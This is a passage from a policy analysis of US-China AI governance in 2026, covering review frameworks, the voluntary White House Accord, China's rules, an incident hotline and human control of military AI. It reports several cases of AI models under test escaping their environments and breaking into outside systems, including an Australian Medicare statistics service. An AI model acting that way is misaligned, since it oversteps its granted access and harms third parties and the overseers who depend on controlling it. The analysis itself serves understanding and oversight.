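Such a bargain would be hard to enforce because a chip works for years after delivery, whereas a government can abandon a safety commitment overnight and may be able to hide that it has done so. Under the November rule, Washington could partly address this by licensing data centres abroad to rent computing power to Chinese companies, then withdrawing the licences if China broke its commitment. Beijing would worry about relying on computers that Washington could switch off. It already restricts imports of the H200 to avoid that kind of dependence.

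## Rules each country sets for its own developers

The United States and China can each restrain AI without the other's cooperation by setting rules for their own laboratories. Each has domestic reasons to do so. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into hospital computers, many of the affected hospitals would be American. The Communist Party would worry about chatbots' answers to Chinese users even if the United States had no AI industry. So far China has written binding rules, while the US federal government has relied mostly on companies' promises.

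### How Washington came back to reviewing models

At the start of his second term, in January 2025, Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, as Abiri recounts. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, traces the administration's later actions on frontier models to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of what Claude Mythos could do to other people's software.

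On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He opens it by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but most of the rest concerns security. Agencies must protect the government's own systems against AI-enabled attacks and work with companies on defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release, as De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

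PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft proposed a 90-day wait and that Trump was due to sign it in late May. He held off after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI. Epoch AI estimated that month that open models, the best of which were mostly Chinese, were about four months behind closed ones. A 90-day wait could therefore have used up most of the American lead in released models, and a 30-day wait about a quarter of it.

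The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It reportedly covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed the framework at the White House, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Outsiders cannot tell which dangers officials test for, or what happens if a model fails.

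### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September, models had begun to do harm that nobody had asked for, which gave people a new reason to worry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in which a model under test reached beyond its test environment, and Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slower development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

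Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The text runs to fewer than 400 words, as New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) points out. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of any company training and deploying frontier models:

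1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
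4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord leaves room for Congress or regulators to turn the four layers into law later, but it creates no legal duty now and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled.

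Much of the accord's text came from Meta, one of the companies it is meant to restrain. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for Xi Jinping, and he circulated a draft before the executives met Trump. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Amazon's absence from the accord matters because the company makes Ergo, the best American open-weight model as of early December.

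The Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is meant to follow up. It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. It is building a system through which laboratories would warn the government early of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), but the task force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

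On 3 December the White House published the Accord's first deadlines, which it had agreed with the companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

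These dates put the auditors in place a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. Each company also writes its own standards, so a company with lax ones could pass easily. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence means. A company could ask the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or request an assessment too narrow to cover the main dangers. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. Financial auditors work under shared rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest because a company that pays its own auditor is tempted to seek a favorable audit.

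Even a perfect audit would establish only that a company's controls work. The Accord does not limit how fast anyone may build more capable models, so it does not slow the race in Gan's economic model. The Accord could still prevent some accidents. A laboratory that had to fix its test environments before running the next test might have avoided several of the incidents that led to the Accord.

### China's binding rules

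Over four years, China has introduced what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system of compulsory registration and testing of models. Experts from industry, universities and government write technical standards for it, and regulators revise the system as the technology changes.

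China's rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) took effect in August 2023. Providers must file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". The rules cover services offered to the public, so a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research seems to fall outside them. A very capable model could still do damage from inside the laboratory, as the American incidents showed.

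China's regulators at first focused mainly on what AI systems said, because they wanted to stop chatbots and recommendation software from weakening the state's control of information. More recently they have used the same tools to regulate what AI systems do. China now requires AI-generated content to stay labelled from the developer to the reader, and it has strict rules for companion chatbots, which can strongly affect lonely users without saying anything political. It has also begun to develop safeguards for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending messages or changing files.

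A regulator that can make a company test its chatbot's political answers can also make it test whether the model would help someone produce a pathogen, but tests of political answers have had much longer to develop. Sheehan notes that technical research on the safety of frontier models is a newer field in China than in the United States. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reported in 2025 that Chinese groups had more than doubled their output of papers on the subject in a year. Paper counts are weak evidence of what companies do, however, because a laboratory can publish safety research without applying it to the models it releases.

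China's laws for AI developers are much stricter than American ones, but recent Chinese models suggest that they have not yet produced strong safeguards against the worst kinds of misuse. Moonshot's Kimi K3 would write exploits, and GLM-5.2 had laxer safeguards on biology than American models. When Moonshot later weakened the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, it described this as its own policy. The leading American companies have done more about some of the gravest dangers, despite having few federal obligations.

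### Whether the race erodes the rules

Abiri argues that competition pushes governments to give up such rules. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk, so a country should win first and regulate afterwards. This belief makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, rules slow developers down noticeably, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

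His American evidence is mostly about the arguments people make. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state laws could hurt competitiveness and national security, and offered a voluntary partnership instead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China.

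For China, Abiri points to the generative AI rules. The first draft would have required services to get a licence before launch and to produce only true and accurate output. The final version of July 2023 dropped both requirements, and Reuters judged it "far less onerous". Abiri concedes that he has to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts, because officials do not deliberate in the open. There is also a simpler explanation for dropping the accuracy requirement. No chatbot in 2023 could have met it, so regulators would have had to drop it even without an American rival.

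The American evidence has the same problem. Politicians plainly use the race to argue against rules, but that does not show they would regulate more without it. Companies in any industry dislike expensive rules. People who run or invest in AI companies also gave some of the largest personal donations that MAGA Inc., a fundraising committee aligned with Trump, received in 2025, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife. The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 fits Abiri's theory, but an investor would prefer a shorter review whether the competitor was Chinese or American.

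There is better evidence that rules do not slow a country down much. Chinese companies had to register and test their models throughout the years in which they nearly caught up with American companies, and Sheehan judges that the regulations did not dramatically slow innovation. Abiri argues that good rules often speed innovation up, as environmental standards did for the car industry. That comparison seems loose, since a carmaker that meets an emissions standard late loses sales, whereas a government may think that falling behind in AI could make it lose a war. China's experience is also weak evidence about stricter rules, because registering a finished chatbot is easy compared with proving that a model is safe before training it.

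Several events of 2026 count against any strong version of Abiri's claim:

- Washington restored a form of the pre-release review that Trump had abolished, while the gap with China was narrowing.
- In June it used export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, two of the leading American models.
- New York and California passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury, after the proposed ban on state rules had failed in Congress.
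- Beijing extended its rules to companion chatbots and agents, and in October proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware.

Congress has also begun to consider binding federal rules. *The Frontier Act*, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would set up federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. A bipartisan draft from the time of the June order would have combined a federal framework with a temporary override of certain state laws, so a national rule could be stricter or looser than the current laws in California and New York.

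In the American cases, visible dangers changed policy. Mythos led to the June order, and models that broke into other companies' systems led to the Accord. The race seems to have influenced how strict the response was. The review is short, the Accord is voluntary, and neither limits development. Abiri's theory explains why these measures are weak better than it explains why the government acted at all. The Fable shutdown fits his theory poorly because it hurt an American company in the middle of the race, though the government aimed it at foreign users.

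### AI safety in parallel

In July 2026, after Trump and Xi had agreed at their Beijing summit to set up a dialogue on AI, Sheehan suggested that if each government will regulate AI for its own reasons, the two can help each other do it better. Under this approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country keeps advancing the technology and reduces the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The most important decisions are made within each country, and a binding agreement would be a bonus.

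The United States has the most to offer on testing. Its experts could explain how they check whether a model can invent a new pathogen or deliberately escape its operator's control. China could explain how to run a registration system and keep technical standards up to date. Sheehan thinks Americans can borrow useful parts of Chinese regulation, as Chinese experts already do with American ideas. He does not want the United States to copy the whole system, much of which conflicts with free speech and with American limits on state power over companies. The less sensitive exchanges could take place in Track II dialogues.

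Sharing tests is risky because a good test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. Sheehan proposes weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If it makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should want even an adversary to use it. When the trade-off is less favorable, officials could discuss their general approach to testing without sharing the methods. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody measures safety on a scale that would give a figure like 25%. Officials would have to judge each case, and a cautious security agency might refuse to share in nearly all of them.

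Sheehan rules out trading safety measures for concessions such as looser chip controls. Making AI safe is a long job with new problems every few months, and a government that took it on only to get chips would do it badly. He thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only chips. MacCarthy and Schonander reach the same conclusion. An exchange without concessions is also easier to keep going, because neither side can accuse the other of withholding a promised concession.

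### What neither side can see

The proposal's second purpose is to let each government know roughly what the other is doing about safety. Without information, Sheehan writes, leaders in both countries will assume the other side is sacrificing safety to win. He does not expect Americans to believe a Chinese official who says Beijing takes a risk "very seriously". But several hours of technical discussion usually reveal whether the other government has thought hard about a danger, and an official can combine that impression with an analysis of its interests.

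This shows whether a government understands a risk, but not whether its laboratories are guarding against it. A government may understand a danger and still let its companies skip a test in a close race. The officials who attend a safety dialogue are also likely to be those who care most about safety, so they may give too favorable an impression of their country. Sheehan accepts that the talks offer no guarantee and that his approach may not be enough as the technology advances.

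How much this matters depends on how confident a country needs to be that its rival will hold back. In the worked example of the race, a chance slightly better than one in four was enough at medium risks, and a good conversation might provide that much confidence. A country that also fears living under the winner has to be far surer, and a conversation between rivals is unlikely to make it so. Safety in parallel therefore suits precautions that are worth taking for their domestic benefits alone, such as securing a test environment, much better than any step that would let the rival get ahead.

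Each side already has grounds for suspicion. The Chinese can point to a New York Times report, recounted by Basu, that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report appeared the day Trump signed the Accord. Americans can point to K3. American secrecy adds to the suspicion, since Chinese officials can read the short Accord but not the August framework, and the auditors will report to the companies' own boards. Washington could publish the framework without sensitive test details and ask the companies to release summaries of what their auditors examined and found. Beijing could do the same with its security assessments. Neither would have to trust the other or give anything up, although summaries written by the party under suspicion would persuade only people who were already partly convinced.

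## What government talks have produced

American and Chinese officials have seldom met about AI. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the subject and to set up a communication line for AI incidents, and both have publicly confirmed this. Most of the other public information about the talks comes from American officials, especially Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### From Geneva to Beijing

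The two governments first held official talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for turning a meeting about AI risks into one about politics and trade. Talks on AI risks need both engineers who can explain how a laboratory tests a model for knowledge of pathogens and diplomats who can make commitments on a government's behalf.

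China may have sent diplomats because it mainly wanted to discuss American restrictions on Chinese AI. American chip controls were then about a year and a half old, and Beijing protested against the restrictions in its public account of the meeting.

The talks then lapsed, apart from a statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on nuclear weapons in late 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Both governments therefore supported the dialogue, but the description of a protocol and its purpose came from Bessent.

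Bessent also told CNBC that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. The United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangement and "then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Such an arrangement would involve little mutual learning, and a Chinese official would struggle to defend it at home.

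### The Washington agreement

Officials met in Chengdu in July, where they argued about distillation. They met again in the United States just before the September summit. China's Commerce Ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariffs and investment. Bessent called the talks "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans used the talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

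The advantage of holding AI talks inside trade talks is that the trade teams meet often and have their presidents' attention, so the two governments don't need to schedule separate meetings on AI. But trade negotiators are no more likely than diplomats to know how to contain a model during a test. Their job is also to bargain, while MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks free of bargaining and separate from export controls.

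After the summit, the two governments published almost the same text. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the same risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each text also has one sentence on a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

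The difference over the date is small, though a meeting in October would have fit only the American wording. The difference over the name is odder, because the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government still called it AI in its own list of what they had agreed.

The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and it had not been concluded either. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

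Washington soon made clear that it wanted the talks to stay limited. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. Trump had said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

### Shenzhen and the November round

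On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject.

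Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and always keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism.

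These positions conflict less than the headlines suggested. Trump objected to rules for the whole world, while Xi asked for coordination between two countries. In the Chinese account, Trump also called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". Xi's words were vague. He speaks of AI's "security risks" in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), but of "safety risks" in the shorter version Xinhua supplied to the Chinese government's website. The Chinese word *anquan* means both. An American official would send different people to a meeting about safety (models that misbehave) than to one about security (spies and hackers), so the ambiguity could lead to a repeat of the Geneva talks.

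It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. The governments had announced no date for it by 17 November. Neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting nor Bessent's, which AsiaOne carried the next day, mentions a round, and Xinhua's doesn't mention the incident channel either. Bessent claimed an understanding about AI in military decisions, but the Chinese account does not include it in that form. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. The second explanation fits Bessent's speech, and The Korea Times had guessed in September that "by November" referred to Shenzhen. If that explanation is right, the second exchange consisted of a few sentences between the two presidents, with no engineers involved.

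Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Their main remaining business is trade. An agreement on AI among all the G20's members looks unlikely, because the United States, the host, has asked the group not to govern AI. The two presidents could still set a date for the next round of talks or settle how the incident channel will work. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the whole relationship, and it might be convenient to include both items there.

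### How an incident channel would work

The September texts give few details about how the channel would work. The White House did not define what counts as an incident, and neither government has said who would staff the channel or what should happen after a call. In mid-November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, so it may not yet exist.

The AI agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 illustrate what it would be for. In June, for instance, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

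Suppose the same thing happens to a hospital group in Guangzhou. Its security staff see a skilled intruder coming from American computers and moving through their network faster than a person could, which looks to them like an American intelligence operation. Beijing might respond by breaking into American hospitals' networks, or at least by preparing to. Washington could call promptly to explain that a company lost control of a model during a test, that the break-in was an accident, and that the company has now shut the model down.

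#### What triggers a call

The United States proposed reporting incidents that count as threats to national security. That standard leaves a great deal to the judgement of an official who may have only an hour to decide. If an incident affected a hospital's appointment system, for example, the official would have good reasons to decide that it didn't qualify, since calling to report it would be embarrassing and the hospital might never notice.

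A trigger based on events would leave less room for this. Each government could promise to call whenever one of its developers' models has entered a computer in the other country without permission, or has escaped and the developer cannot find or stop it. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1971, to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Such a rule would plainly cover the Guangzhou break-in, which the American proposal might not.

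AI companies run many tests. If small breaches turn out to be common, a low threshold would send so many reports over the line that the people answering it would stop treating any of them as urgent. The governments might need a slower written report for minor cases.

#### Who answers

Before Washington can call anyone about an escaped model, the company has to notice the escape and tell the government. The early-warning system that the Super Intelligence Force is building for American laboratories would be the domestic half of the channel, and China would need an equivalent. If a laboratory discovers a break-in weeks later in old logs, the warning will come too late to prevent a misunderstanding.

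The person who answers in Beijing then has to reach someone who can check the hospital's network and someone who can stop a retaliatory attack. Trade officials have run the talks so far, but they are unlikely to be the right people for either task. On the American side, the call might go through the Treasury, whose staff would have to find the same kinds of people in Washington. Each government can solve this problem by naming an office with technical staff on duty at all hours, but neither has said it is doing so.

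#### What the caller can reveal

Some facts are useful to the other side and reveal little. Washington could tell Beijing when the break-in began, which internet addresses the model used, which systems it reached and when the company shut it down. Chinese investigators could compare this with the hospital's own records and see for themselves whether the intrusion had stopped. They would not need to know how capable the model is or what the company was testing.

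Explaining how the model got in is harder. If it found an unknown flaw in widely used software, the hospital needs the details to close it, but those details would also give Chinese intelligence a way into every American computer running that software. Washington could send Beijing the times and addresses at once, tell the software's maker about the flaw, and share the details with Beijing when a fix is ready. The hospital would stay exposed a little longer, but no longer than other users of the software.

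#### What a call cannot do

A list of addresses cannot prove that the break-in was an accident, because a spy agency that had been caught would give the same explanation. The explanation is more believable the first time it is given, and when the target is a hospital rather than a missile factory. It would no longer be believable after several "accidents" at targets of interest to spies.

The channel is also of limited use for open-weight models, which matter most on the Chinese side. If a criminal gang alters a downloaded copy of Kimi and uses it to attack an American bank, the Chinese government will know no more than the bank does and have nothing to report. The US government could still use the channel to ask whether the Chinese state was involved, and a quick denial with some evidence would be useful. The channel connects only the two countries, so it would not have helped Australia.

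A false alarm is dangerous mainly because of how the other side might respond. Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that EconoTimes summarises, argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common understanding of how to respond. He worries that one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack. To fix that, officials would have to supplement calls by rehearsing a few hypothetical incidents together, including one in which the caller does not yet know what happened.

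### Hotlines that worked and lines that rang

Cold War hotlines are the usual precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct link in 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. Operators tested the link around the clock.

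The hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why American aircraft were flying towards the area. The Soviets could see the planes and might have misread their purpose. An AI accident would create much the same situation, in which one government has to explain something alarming that its rival can already see.

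Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a much worse record. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for Asia policy, complained that the few times Washington had used its hotlines to Beijing, they had rung for hours in an empty room. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

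Beijing's reasons matter for the AI channel. Beijing said in 2023 that the shooting had spoiled the atmosphere for a conversation. Chinese officials tend to treat contact as part of the political relationship, so taking a call during a quarrel looks like a concession. Many also suspect that crisis lines encourage the United States to operate ships and planes close to China by making it safer to do so. American officials think the lines should be used precisely when relations are bad.

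An AI line might do better because someone reporting an escaped model is admitting a mistake and offering useful information, and the other side loses little by listening. A civilian line may also survive a quarrel more easily than a military one. Two weeks after China refused Austin's call, its top diplomat, Wang Yi, met the American secretary of state in Munich. Still, a line inside the trade talks could stop working if the trade truce collapsed, and nobody will know how Beijing behaves until a real incident happens when relations are bad. Regular test calls would be an easy way to check whether anyone answers.

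### How far the talks should go

The Americans who want these talks disagree about what they are for. MacCarthy and Schonander, who have the most modest aims, want government experts from both countries to compare methods for dealing with a few technical problems: models that help with cyberattacks, models that help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models whose mistakes could damage power grids or other critical systems. The experts would discuss how to test models for these dangers before release and how to keep them doing what their users intend. Each delegation would include both senior officials and technical staff. The governments would not aim for a treaty or even shared norms.

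Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, agrees that the dialogue will not be arms control but thinks it could become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments draw red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models and their use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for soon, and would postpone red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Chris McGuire goes furthest, hoping for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI and, to a lesser degree, American AI.

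Events since the summer have mostly supported MacCarthy and Schonander's view of what is possible. The September text refers to exchanging views, and Bessent's agenda for November was close to theirs. But MacCarthy and Schonander may have been too cautious about crisis management. They suggested only that each side might promise to contact the other between meetings if something extraordinary happened, and two months later the governments agreed on a channel for that purpose.

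The channel also makes it harder to keep the talks purely technical, because to use it the governments have to agree on what counts as an incident, and that definition is already a small red line. It is a good one to start with, since neither government wants its companies to lose control of a model. Triolo's other subjects are harder because both countries' intelligence agencies will want to use AI for hacking, and a rule against stealing models would bring up the dispute over distillation.

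Neither government has visibly supported McGuire's version. Trump does not want guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead, and Xi has called for coordination and human control without proposing a limit on development. Having experts compare tests may make each country's models safer, and a good incident channel may prevent an unintended war, but only McGuire's version addresses whether governments have a reason to slow down.

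### Unofficial talks

Track II dialogues, such as the one between Brookings and Tsinghua University, let people discuss subjects that officials can't yet discuss. A retired general or a computer scientist can propose a definition of an AI incident without committing a government to it, and can find out privately which parts the other side would reject. In March 2024, two months before the Geneva meeting, leading Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither government has adopted these red lines, but the agreement suggests that the experts are closer to each other's positions than the officials are.

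China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a Brookings discussion of the official dialogue in October. According to EconoTimes, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these. Unofficial (Track II) talks would suit such exchanges, but they would suit the incident channel less well once it is running, because only officials can call off a retaliatory attack and Track II participants seldom know what their intelligence agencies are doing.

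### China's proposed world body

China also wants a wider forum. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. A year later, Xi argued at the city's AI conference for shared governance rules and technical standards. The proposal has an obvious appeal to poorer countries, which have little say over a technology that two countries dominate. The organization would also give China a leading role in writing the standards. Luong's account of the spread of Chinese open-weight models suggests that many of those poorer countries will be running Chinese software anyway.

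The Trump administration's objection to "global governance" seems to rule out American membership of the Chinese organisation. But Americans have helped build forums that leave China out. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 to share research and testing methods, did not include China among its first members. At a 2026 meeting of the G7 group of rich democracies, a US-led coalition to shape AI rules was suggested. MacCarthy and Schonander regret China's absence from the network. They would keep the bilateral talks separate from both the Chinese organisation and the American coalition, though the talks could later grow into a wider network of technical experts.

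That seems sensible for now, because a quarrel about who should write the world's rules could easily use up the few hours the two governments spend discussing AI. But it leaves other countries dependent on talks they cannot attend. If the OpenAI model had broken into a more sensitive Australian system, Canberra would have needed a quick call as much as Beijing would.

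## Keeping humans in military decisions

American and Chinese leaders have reached two understandings about AI in war. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions. Both address the fear that software could start or widen a war that neither government wants. Human approval would reduce that danger but not eliminate it, even if a senior officer approved every use of force.

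### How military AI could turn a crisis into a war

Suppose China holds a large exercise around Taiwan and American warships move closer. Officers on each side use AI to sort reports from satellites, radars and drones and to suggest responses. If Chinese commanders believe that American software can find their missile launchers and assign a weapon to each within minutes, they will think they have less time to find out what the ships are doing. They may fire early, or let their own software fire without waiting for orders. American commanders who fear for their ships can reason the same way. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, because a force that still waits for human approval after its rival has stopped doing so may lose its weapons before it can use them.

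Governments also send messages by moving forces, and software may misread those messages. A carrier sailing towards Taiwan could be a warning or the start of an attack. An AI system has few real cases from which to learn the difference, because American and Chinese forces last fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s. Drones make signals harder for people to read too, because if one swerves into a ship, the crew cannot tell whether someone ordered it to.

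A person can sometimes catch such a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the warning.

Automated systems can also trigger reactions in each other. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and American share prices fell by about 9% before recovering, all within roughly half an hour. A five-second halt in one important market helped to stop the fall. Two fleets of armed drones could react to each other in a similar way, but there is no equivalent of an exchange to halt the fighting. In a wargame that RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation,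 though the result reflects only what the players and designers thought plausible.

The most serious danger may be that AI could make hidden nuclear weapons easier to find by combining data from many kinds of sensors. A country deters a nuclear attack by keeping some weapons where an enemy cannot find them, such as on submarines or mobile launchers. China has more reason to worry than the United States because it had about 600 warheads in 2025, against some 3,700 in the American stockpile. If Chinese leaders came to doubt that enough of their missiles would survive an attack, they might build more or prepare to launch them on warning, before the incoming missiles landed. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American strike on these missiles meant only to protect ships could look like an attack on China's nuclear deterrent.

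AI could also make a crisis safer. Better analysis might show that a suspicious launch is a test, and faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. Whether they would use that time depends on how much they fear being attacked first.

Requiring a person to approve each attack is most useful for preventing automated systems from fighting each other by accident. It also gives a person the chance to recognize a false alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. It does much less to reduce the pressure to decide quickly, and nothing to reduce Beijing's fear of losing its hidden missiles, because Beijing would have that fear whether a human or a program ordered the strike.

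### The nuclear statement of 2024

Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima during a 90-minute meeting, after China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. It was the first time the two countries had agreed on the point, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting.

The Lima commitment covers little beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still process the satellite data that warns of an attack, estimate how many missiles are coming and recommend a response. A president with perhaps ten minutes to decide would depend heavily on that advice, even though the decision would formally remain human. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration had made a broader promise to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out the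 president's decision. The Lima statement does not cover the actions that inform the decision, and it includes no way to verify compliance.

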